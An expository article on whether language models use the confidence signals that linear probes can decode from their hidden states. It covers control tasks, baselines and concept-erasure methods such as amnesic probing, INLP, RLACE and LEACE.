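# Decodable versus used information in language model confidence representations

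## What it means for a model to use a confidence signal it carries

Large language models give wrong answers in much the same tone as right ones, but researchers can often predict which answers are wrong by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations. This shows that an outsider can extract information about correctness from the model, but it doesn't show that the model's own output depends on that information. Some have conflated the two and concluded that the model "knows" when it is wrong.

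*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap between a model's answers and what a classifier can read from its internal state with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" a probability of 0.20, so a user who sees only the likeliest word sees "yes". A classifier trained on the model's internal state puts the chance that this answer is wrong at 0.9. The study used two old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the classifier beat the model's own answers by less than a percentage point on one set of yes-no questions, but by about twenty points (71.0 against 50.4 per cent) on a set of true and false claims. The paper notes in a footnote that a successful classifier does not show that the model uses the information the classifier found.

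A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer in a stack reads this vector and adds its result to it, forming a running sum called the residual stream. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. The model predicts the next token entirely from the last layer's hidden state at the last position.

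The classifier in the Sting example is a linear probe. To build one, researchers record the model's hidden state h for many answers and label each answer right or wrong. Without changing the model, they then train weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A common measure of success on new questions is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe can reach 0.9 even if every probability it gives is too high.

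### Decodable and used

A property is decodable from a hidden state when a probe can predict it from that hidden state on new examples. The claim is relative to a kind of probe and to a population of inputs. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, ties it to information theory. Let Z be the property, H(Z) the uncertainty about it in bits, and L the probe's average prediction loss, also in bits. The information I that hidden states carry about Z then satisfies

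I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half of a model's answers are wrong, the entropy of correctness, H(Z), is one bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.7 bits proves that the hidden states carry at least 0.3 bits about correctness. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe may exist. The bound doesn't depend on how later layers use the hidden states, and it would hold even if those layers were removed.

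A model uses the information when changing it inside the model, with the rest held as fixed as possible, changes a named behaviour. Write B for some measure of that behaviour. Then

use = |B(intact) − B(signal removed)| − average of |B(intact) − B(unrelated change of equal size)|

A model's use of a correctness signal can be measured as the effect of removing the signal minus the effect of removing random directions of the same size. The subtraction is needed because any sizeable disturbance of a hidden state is liable to change the output. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model hedges on 40 per cent of the questions it gets wrong and 10 per cent of those it gets right, a gap of 30 points. Removing the correctness signal shrinks the gap to 12 points, while removing random directions shrinks it to 27. The signal's removal therefore reduces the gap by 18 points, of which 3 are attributable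 to general damage and 15 to the model's use of the signal. Amnesic probing, which erases a decodable property and then observes the model's behaviour, is an experiment of this kind.

The 15-point result would hold for hedging under that prompt, at the layer and token positions where the experimenters intervened. The same signal might not affect which answer the model picks, or might matter only when the prompt invites the model to admit ignorance.

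Where in the sequence a signal is read matters just as much, as the Sting example shows. Liu and colleagues fed the model the question together with a candidate answer and trained their probe on the final hidden state. The "yes" is already part of the input by then, so that hidden state cannot have shaped it and can at most shape the words that follow. A separate test is needed to show whether a similar signal exists one token earlier, where it could still affect the answer.

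### Why decoding comes cheaply

A hidden state usually has thousands of dimensions and encodes many features of the preceding text, such as its topic, its phrasing and the names in it. Many of these features can correlate with error. If a model does worse on obscure people than on famous ones, a probe that detects only obscurity will predict errors better than chance. A probe can also combine a dozen such weak hints into one good score, but the model's later layers may not combine them the same way. The probe learns its weights from labels that the researchers supplied, after the weights of the later layers have already been set.

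Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes to detect truth that were highly accurate on simple factual sentences, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in the negated sentences.

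These problems are older than the interest in confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued the linguistic properties they could decode from neural networks. One suspicion at the time was that the probe itself might be computing these properties rather than reading them from the network.

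Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check how much a probe relies on memorising labels. They used probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task "selectivity".

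A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2 on the random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 on the real tags and 92.8 on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. On a second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one (93.0 against 92.3). Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity for parts of speech to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. These results are much of the reason linear probes became the default, though the linear probe also memorised 71 per cent of the random tags.

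Some researchers have criticised the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied it to a method that elicits the property by prompting the model, and the method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Hidden states carry word identity, which determines the random tag, and this undermines the control's assumption that a random labelling cannot be present in them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with, roughly, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure does not require hand-tuning the probe's size.

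Control tasks are still used, and a recent one carries over well to confidence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To account for this, the experimenters trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Someone testing a correctness probe could similarly shuffle "right" and "wrong" labels within each topic to check whether the probe detects more than the topic.

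Passing such a check doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which uses small formal tasks, control probes for parity stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50 per cent baseline, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent. This is about as clean as a probing result gets, but it establishes only that the information could be decoded.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) challenged the inference that a model needs the information it encodes. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only past-tense sentence pairs, about 70,000 of them, so tense could not help a model choose between answers. They trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences from the models' hidden states. For one recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8 per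 cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Chance was 50 per cent. Probes for the grammatical number of subjects and objects gave similar results.

Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the tense probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, still above chance and still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The letter was unrelated to the right answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

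Later citations tend to overlook a limit of the experiment. A model that never needed tense during training might still respond to it if later given sentences in mixed tenses, and the main experiments did not intervene on the hidden states to check. They do show that a property can be highly decodable even when training gave the model no reason to rely on it. A modern language model, pretrained on a vast range of text, should hold far more of this incidental information than a small sentence encoder.

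### When the signal counts as the model's own

A teacher may be able to predict from a pupil's handwriting that an answer is wrong, but the handwriting is not the pupil's doubt. Similarly, a signal decoded from a model can predict whether the model's answer is correct. Calling that signal "the model's confidence" makes a stronger claim, that it affects the model in some of the ways doubt affects a person.

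Some philosophers would require less. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a long tradition that holds that representing something is fundamentally a matter of carrying information about it. On this view, a good probe provides most of what is needed to show that a model represents confidence. But the models trained on the tense-blind sets above also carried plenty of information about tense, and that information does not explain how they judged their sentence pairs.

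Harding starts from the way people use representations to explain why a system succeeds. One such explanation is that a model would have got the verb wrong if it had not represented the subject as singular. A correlation between hidden states and the property cannot support a claim of that form. Harding therefore adds to the information condition a condition of use, which requires that the system draw on the information to perform its task. If the information about the property, as the later layers would read it, were reduced and the hidden state were otherwise unchanged, the output should get worse.

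It is hard both to remove a piece of information from a hidden state and to leave the rest intact. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as proxies for those layers. An intervention counts as a removal only if it makes every successful and plausible probe less certain. To be plausible, a probe must, among other things, be linear and no larger than necessary. A hidden state also carries many other properties, so probes for those properties must give nearly the same predictions after the intervention as before.

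Then the output has to worsen in the expected way. Harding gives a referee's example of a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children". If the probability of "is" falls from 99 per cent to 50 and "are" gets the rest, the model had been using information about singular and plural. If "was" rises to 99 per cent instead, something else has broken, because "was" is singular too. For confidence, the model would have to stop hedging mainly on its wrong answers, and garbled sentences would not count.

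Harding presents these conditions as an ideal that real experiments approximate to varying degrees. The conditions also make whether a model uses a signal depend on the task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general theory of representation should avoid this. This dependence helps when studying confidence, because hedging, declining and answering are different tasks, and a model may use a signal for one but not the others.

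Herrmann and Levinstein reach a similar condition from the theory of belief. In both everyday psychology and decision theory, beliefs guide action. A language model acts by producing a probability distribution over the next token, so an internal state counts as a belief only if it helps determine that distribution in a way that makes the model perform better when the belief is true. They imagine pushing a model's internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards representing the sentence as false, then asking which of two record players, at $50 and $75, would save money. A model that relied on the state would now recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. Use is one of four conditions in their account, along with accuracy, coherence across logically related sentences, and uniformity across subjects, and each is a matter of degree. Studies of correctness probes usually provide evidence for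 accuracy but little for the other three conditions.

One could object that people do not always act on their degrees of belief. A guest who is fairly sure that her host has the date wrong may keep quiet out of politeness, but her doubt is still real. Similarly, a model might be genuinely uncertain and still answer without hedging because its training rewarded unhedged answers.

But the guest's doubt would show in other situations, such as when she turned down a bet on the date or looked it up once she was alone. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this. They require that the model *tend* to use the representation, and its output also depends on things other than its beliefs. They point out that a model aiming to tell the truth and a model aiming to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, yet would behave quite differently. Use in this sense is a capacity that shows across situations,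 so one unhedged answer is weak evidence against it.

The claim that a model uses a confidence signal is empty unless some result could count against it, so an experimenter has to name the behaviours and prompts in advance. An effect on hedging then shows that the model uses the signal for hedging. If a test that could have found such an effect finds none, that is evidence only against use for hedging. Claiming that a model carries a correctness signal but never uses it would require such null results across many behaviours and prompts. Herrmann and Levinstein conceded in 2024 that comprehensive tests for use did not yet exist.

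A probe can catch errors even if the model's later layers don't use the confidence signal that the probe detects. A company can run a probe alongside the model and send answers that score below a threshold to a human reviewer. The probe must keep predicting errors on the questions customers ask, which is difficult, as the trouble with negation showed. Whether later layers use the signal matters when the company wants the model itself to hedge whenever the probe's score is low.

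## Choosing which confidence signal to test, and against which behaviour

A company that wants its model to hedge whenever a probe's score is low has to decide what that score should predict. There are four obvious candidates, and they can differ widely. Correctness is whether the answer matches a reference answer. Answerability is whether the question has an answer that the model could know. Output confidence is the probability the model gives its own answer tokens. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model produces when asked how sure it is.

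| Question | Model's reply | Correct | Answerable | Output confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | yes | yes | 0.96 | 95% |
| What is the capital of Kazakhstan? | Almaty | no | yes | 0.91 | 90% |
| What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | W | yes | yes | 0.40 | 45% |
| What number am I thinking of? | I can't know that | no (declined) | no | 0.97 | 5% |

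If the cut-off for high confidence is one half, no two labels sort these questions the same way. The refusal in the last row can have high output confidence because output confidence measures how likely the words are, and "I can't know that" can be a very likely reply. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that the refusals of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, were high-probability text. A grader that marks replies only right or wrong would group such refusals with "Almaty".

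Correctness differs from the other labels because it depends on facts outside the model. The model computes output confidence when it chooses its next token, but it cannot check "Almaty" against an outside source. A probe trained on many capital-city questions could still learn from the researchers' labels that errors cluster in countries whose largest city is not the capital. It would correctly flag "Almaty" as an error for Kazakhstan, but it would also flag "Canberra", the right answer for Australia. The model's later layers need not use this pattern, however well it predicts errors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a probe that recognises only history questions predicts an error about Abraham Lincoln, even though the model has learned about him.

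One way to estimate how much of a correctness signal comes from the question, rather than the model answering it, is to test whether another model can predict the same errors. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave the same questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes to predict each model's correctness from its own hidden states or from another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. But the models' correctness matched on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a probe could do well on Qwen by predicting Llama's errors. When Ashuach and colleagues tested only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes trained on the model's own hidden states did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5 per cent. They had no advantage on mathematics questions, even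 where the models differed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for much larger models. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, fine-tuned to predict correctness from the question alone, were about equally good at predicting Qwen's errors.

The model may still use the shared signal. It might estimate how hard a question is, much as any other model would, and hedge accordingly. But a high AUROC for correctness gives little reason to expect that removing the signal will change the model's behaviour. A tester who wants to know whether the model acts on its own uncertainty might do better to train a probe on output confidence, or to train it on correctness and focus on questions where similar models disagree.

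### Where to read the signal

A signal read after the answer, as in the Sting example, comes too late to affect the answer. To test whether a signal affects the answer or a hedge before it, as in "I think it's Almaty", the tester has to read the hidden state no later than the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing. A reading taken after the answer is suitable only for testing what follows, such as "but I'm not certain" or a confidence rating.

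The boundary is harder to draw when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. One analysis kept only the responses that had stated no answer within 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a word-count classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the lead over the word-count classifier is uncertain (0.118, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.032 to 0.206). The paper also reports that a fine-tuned language model predicts better from the visible text than the word-count classifier does, and that the hidden states do not beat every such text-based predictor. Erasing a signal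 from the hidden states leaves the written reasoning in place, so the model may be able to recover the signal from the text.

The choice of layer also limits the possible effects, since a change at one layer can affect only later layers. Kazei's probe for telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers worked best at the deepest layer of Qwen3-1.7B. A probe that close to the output may partly be detecting the first word of the refusal, which is almost determined by then. The correctness probe worked best around the middle of the network, where more computation remained.

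Probe accuracy alone often can't settle which layer to test. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed the top eight layers of a 36-layer model and found that cross-validated AUROC varied only from 0.873 to 0.878. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco therefore chose the layer using only the training data and scored it once on held-out tasks. This selected layer 30 in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13. Choosing the best layer on the test data would have inflated the score. Kazei similarly warns that taking the best of 29 layers can give a probe a lead of a couple of points even when there is no signal. For a removal test, it is safer to name several layers in advance than to trust the one with the highest score.

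### What removal should change

If the model uses the signal to choose its answers, removing the signal should cause more wrong answers than removing random directions of the same size. The tester should also measure output confidence, because the model could keep the same answers but no longer tend to give the right ones higher probability. In that case, the AUROC of output confidence for correctness would fall while accuracy stayed the same.

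A test of hedging should still measure the gap between the hedging rates on wrong and right answers, rather than the overall rate. If an intervention lowers the rates in the earlier invented example from 40 per cent on wrong answers and 10 per cent on right ones to 32 and 2, the gap is still 30 points. The model hedges less often, but the intervention hasn't changed whatever determines where it hedges. Likewise, a test of stated confidence should check whether the model still gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, not just whether its average confidence changes.

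Abstention here means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge, not refusing a harmful request. If abstention depends on the confidence signal, removing the signal should make the model decline less selectively, so that the questions it declines are no longer mostly ones it would have got wrong. To identify those questions, the tester has to give the same set to the intact model with a prompt that forbids declining. A fall in the number of abstentions would be weaker evidence, since almost anything that makes the model generally more likely to answer could cause it. Some probes that predict correctness before the model answers also track "I don't know" replies, which makes abstention a promising behaviour to test.

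The behaviour has to vary before the intervention for a test to show whether removing a signal changes it. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, 488 of them about events after its training data ended. The model declined 147 of these later questions but none about earlier events, even though it got about two thirds of the obscure earlier ones wrong. Kazei concludes that the cue of a recent date triggered the refusals, not uncertainty about the particular fact. A tester who removed a correctness signal from this model and counted refusals on obscure older questions would find no effect, whether or not the model used the signal.

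### Checking for easy correlates

On the same questions, a probe can succeed without using much information about the model's state. Qwen3-1.7B got 47.3 per cent of the earlier questions right and 19.5 per cent of the later ones, so a probe that only detected "2025" in the question would predict errors better than chance. Kazei therefore compared each probe with four classifiers given only the question's words or simple features such as its length, subject and expected difficulty. In predicting correctness, the hidden-state probe beat the best of these by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. In distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, the probe beat the best classifier by 7.4 points. So on this model, upcoming refusal is a better-supported label than correctness.

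Di Cicco's study provides a cleaner case for correctness. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempted 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and its first attempt passed the unit tests on 40.1 per cent of them. A linear probe on the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, predicted whether that attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, so it might explain some of the probe's success.

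To remove that possibility, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each of the hidden state's 2,560 dimensions to prompt length, using only the training tasks, and subtracted the prediction:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × length)

A new probe on the adjusted states scored 0.842. Three nonlinear models given only the length did no better than the linear one, so the baseline was not low just because it was linear. This is strong evidence that length does not explain the probe's score. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a reader could presumably guess which were hard from the problem statement alone. Di Cicco did not compare the probe with such a reader, and tested only one model. A natural next check would be a probe on another model's hidden states, as in the work of Ashuach and colleagues.

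Output confidence is a harder correlate to deal with because it is part of the model's own processing. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how much probes add to it. The target was per-token loss on Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. On the smallest GPT-2, a probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.549 with this loss. Carmichael then controlled for the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the model gives its most likely next token. This means converting all the variables to ranks, predicting the probe's scores and the losses from the control with linear fits, subtracting those predictions, and correlating what is left. The correlation fell to 0.283. Also controlling for the length of the hidden-state vector brought it to 0.282, and adding the spread of the whole output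 distribution brought it to 0.196.

In a second calculation in the same paper, the first two controls reduce the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, so the exact share they remove depends on the set-up. Across 13 models, these two controls removed 57.7 per cent of the raw correlation on average. The remaining correlation did not help detect the errors that matter most to users, which are confidently stated falsehoods. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes' AUROC for these errors was between 0.499 and 0.568 in three models, close to guessing. "Almaty" in the table above is an error of this kind.

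Whether to control for output confidence depends on the claim being tested. If erasing a direction that mostly carries output confidence, close to the last layer, changes the model's answers, this shows only that the output depends on the state that produces it. But when the claim is about hedging, output confidence may be the signal the model uses, and subtracting it first could remove what the test is meant to find. It therefore makes sense to test the signal both with and without output confidence, and to predict a result for each.

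The choice of control can reverse the ranking of models. In Carmichael's study, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B was among the worst, with a correlation of only 0.091 after the controls, while a Qwen model of about the same size had 0.263. Of the three small models in Kazei's study, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B had the largest correctness signal, and its probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two trivia sets. The two studies used different labels, and Kazei's baselines did not include output confidence, so both could be right. The claim that Llama 3.2 3B has a strong confidence signal is therefore too vague to test.

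A probe may improve when it gets internal features on top of output confidence, even if those features add no information. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. Suppose confidence takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the answer is right 73 per cent of the time at either extreme and 50 per cent of the time in the middle. A linear probe given only confidence can't use it to predict whether the answer is right, because accuracy is the same at both extremes. If the probe also gets the square of confidence, it predicts as well as any probe could from confidence, even though the square contains no information that confidence lacked.

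They also checked how often the mistake happens in practice, using image classifiers instead of language models. They kept each model's real confidence and routing values, the latter of which record how the network directed its computation. They replaced the right-or-wrong labels with random draws whose probability depended only on confidence, so the routing values could not add any information about correctness. A small nonlinear probe still showed a gain from the routing values in 308 of 600 evaluations, while a linear probe showed none.

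The false gains arose because the software kept each nonlinear probe at the point in training where its accuracy was best, while the comparison scored the quality of its probabilities. The confidence-only probe tended to stop early with poorly fitted probabilities, which made the other probe look better by comparison. When Liang and colleagues used the same training runs but selected that point by log loss, which scores probabilities, the false gains fell from 50 in 120 to none.

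The repaired comparison then missed a planted signal of about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A permutation test, which reassigns the routing values among examples with similar outputs, detected it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. Someone probing a language model can run the same kind of checks with little compute. They can draw fake correctness labels from output confidence alone and check that the hidden states appear to add nothing, then plant a signal of the size they hope to find and see whether the comparison detects it.

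### Writing the prediction down

With these choices made, the tester can write the prediction before removing anything. It should name a positive control, an intervention of the same kind that is already known to change the behaviour, so that a null result has some meaning. For hedging, it might read as follows, with the italicised parts to fill in:

> In *model*, a linear probe for *label* reads the hidden state at *position* and *layers*. On new questions its AUROC is *value*, compared with *value* for features of the prompt and *value* for output confidence. Under *prompt*, the intact model hedges on *number* per cent of its wrong answers and *number* per cent of its right ones. If the model uses this signal for hedging, removing it will shrink that gap by at least *number* points more than removing random directions of the same size, and accuracy on *unrelated task* will change by less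 than *number* points. If the extra shrinkage is below *smaller number* points and *positive control* does shrink the gap, the result is evidence that the model does not use the signal for hedging under this prompt, at these layers and this position. Extra shrinkage between the two thresholds is inconclusive.

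## Removing the signal from the hidden states

Once the prediction is on paper, the tester has to delete the signal while disturbing the rest of the hidden state as little as possible. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, worked out a procedure for this. They studied grammar, but the steps need little change for correctness:

1. Train a probe for the property on hidden states from the chosen layer and position. If it does no better than chance on new questions, there is nothing to erase.
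2. Fit an eraser on the same training questions. An eraser is a function that takes a hidden state and returns an edited one.
3. Set aside questions that played no part in fitting the eraser and edit their hidden states. Train a fresh probe on half of them and check that it fails on the other half.
4. Put the questions to the model again. At the chosen layer, replace the hidden state with its edited version and let the later layers run as usual.
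5. Compare the model's behaviour with that of the intact model, and with that of a model that has lost random directions instead.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The original probe's failure on the edited hidden states is weak evidence that the signal is gone, because a new probe may still succeed by using a different direction. Training the new probe on the questions used to fit the eraser doesn't solve the problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that after LEACE, an eraser described below, a fully trained linear probe gives all of those questions the same score by construction. Its failure on them is therefore no evidence about new questions.

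### What amnesic probing found in BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT, an older language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. They erased one grammatical property at a time from its last hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT got about 94 per cent right before any erasure. The numbers in brackets in the table are the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

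| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure, % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure, % | Word accuracy after random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (subject, object and so on) | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
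| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 28 percentage points more than removing the same number of random directions. Erasing information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although a probe could detect them far better than chance. BERT's last hidden state therefore carried phrase-boundary information that the model did not need to predict words.

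Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how much the model relies on the property. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and behavioural effect was only about 0.09 in size, with a p-value of 0.87. This is weak support for the conclusion, because it rests on only six points and raw accuracy overstates how well the named-entity probe does. Always guessing the most common class would score 86 per cent on that task. Ranking the probes by how much they improve on that kind of guess raises the correlation with the loss in word accuracy to about 0.77. The number of directions removed also ranged from 22 to 738, which makes the effects hard to compare, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because they were decodable and removing them did no harm.

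Even that result holds only for the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and erased phrase boundaries at earlier layers, the loss was largest in the middle layers, around 5 to 7, though it was small for phrase starts. BERT may use phrase boundaries in those layers and no longer use them by the last one. This is another reason to erase the correctness signal at several layers.

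With the word hidden, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0 per cent to 33.3, against 54.6 for random removal. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82 per cent to 17, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34. BERT predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the erasure and for 3,982 afterwards. A model without part-of-speech information should make this sort of mistake, so the result meets Harding's requirement that the output worsen in the expected way.

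Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The information control is the random removal in the table. The selectivity control (unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name) tests whether the eraser removed more than the intended property. They attached the true label to each edited hidden state, as a short learned vector, and retrained the final word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the earlier drop. Accuracy recovered to between 92.7 and 97.3 per cent for five of the properties but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had also removed other useful information.

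The selectivity control is harder to apply to confidence. In BERT, accuracy often ended up above its original 94 per cent, partly because the labels themselves help to predict words. If an experimenter tells a model which of its answers are wrong and trains it to hedge, it can learn to hedge almost perfectly, even if its original hedging depended on something else that the eraser destroyed. The experimenter would at least have to give the intact model the same labels and training and compare the two models.

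### Erasing along a probe's direction

The simplest eraser starts from the probe's weights w. It measures how far the hidden state h extends in the direction of w and subtracts that part:

h′ = h − w (w·h) / (w·w)

Projecting the probe's direction out of the hidden states removes one dimension and guarantees that the original probe gives every answer the same score. A new probe may still recover the information, because several directions can each carry part of it and only one has been removed.

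Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this by repetition. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no new probe beats guessing. With weights w₁ to wₙ from n rounds, the result is

h′ = Pₙ … P₂P₁h, where Pᵢ = I − wᵢwᵢᵀ / (wᵢ·wᵢ)

Here I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, and each Pᵢ deletes one direction. INLP guarantees only that the last probe failed. Each round removes one dimension for a property with two classes, but the number removed grows quickly with more classes. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions for grammatical role, in 18 rounds with 41 classes each.

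INLP needs so many rounds because the direction that best predicts a property is usually the wrong one to delete. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) proves this for linear regression probes. If X is the matrix of hidden states, with one row per example, and y lists the labels, the best regression weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. INLP deletes that direction first. Deleting Xᵀy instead, the covariance between the hidden states and the label, prevents linear regression from predicting the property after a single step. When there are two classes and the data are centred on zero, Xᵀy points from the mean of one class to the mean of the other.

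### Why equal class means defeat every linear probe

Suppose that right and wrong answers have the same mean hidden state, m. A linear probe's average score is then w·m + b for right answers and exactly the same for wrong ones. The individual scores still vary, but this doesn't help the probe. The usual training losses are convex, which implies that a group's average loss is never lower than the loss from giving every member the group's average score. Therefore, for any weights and with z as the label,

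average of loss(w·h + b, z) ≥ average of loss(w·m + b, z)

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that ignores the hidden state and gives every answer the same score. No linear probe can do better when the class means are equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, also proved the converse, that the class means must be equal if no linear probe can beat a constant score under any convex loss. An eraser therefore defeats all linear probes exactly when it makes the class means equal.

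The result concerns loss and may not hold for AUROC. He and colleagues warn that a linear score can still rank the classes when their means are equal. Suppose every wrong answer scores 0, while nine in ten right answers score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both averages are 0, but a random right answer outranks a random wrong one 90 per cent of the time. Training a probe to convergence with the usual loss would not produce such a score, but trying many directions and keeping the one with the best AUROC might.

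Three erasers aim at equal means, or at the same result by another route. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection. It uses the formula for a single probe direction, but replaces w with c, the difference between the class means:

h′ = h − c (c·h) / (c·c)

Mean projection makes the class means equal on the data used to compute them, and it removes one dimension when there are two classes. In tests on word vectors, it hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. However, a few extreme examples can shift a class mean and therefore change the direction the method removes.

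Adversarial erasure (RLACE), from the 2022 paper by Ravfogel and colleagues, sets up a contest between a probe and a projection P that may delete at most k directions:

min over w, max over P, of the sum of loss(z, w·Ph)

RLACE adjusts the probe's weights w to lower the loss and the projection P to raise it. No formula gives the solution for the logistic loss, a common choice for classifiers, so RLACE widens the search to include blends of projections and improves w and P in turn by small steps. This often finds a good low-dimensional erasure, but the user must choose k, the number of dimensions to remove, and check that the search succeeded. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, RLACE came close to complete erasure, while LEACE achieved it and was about a hundred times faster.

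Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states, among all erasers that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift. Its general formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction without correlations, P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two classes, and provided the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states can be inverted, the formula reduces to

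h′ = h − c [w·(h − m)] / (w·c), where w = Σ⁻¹c

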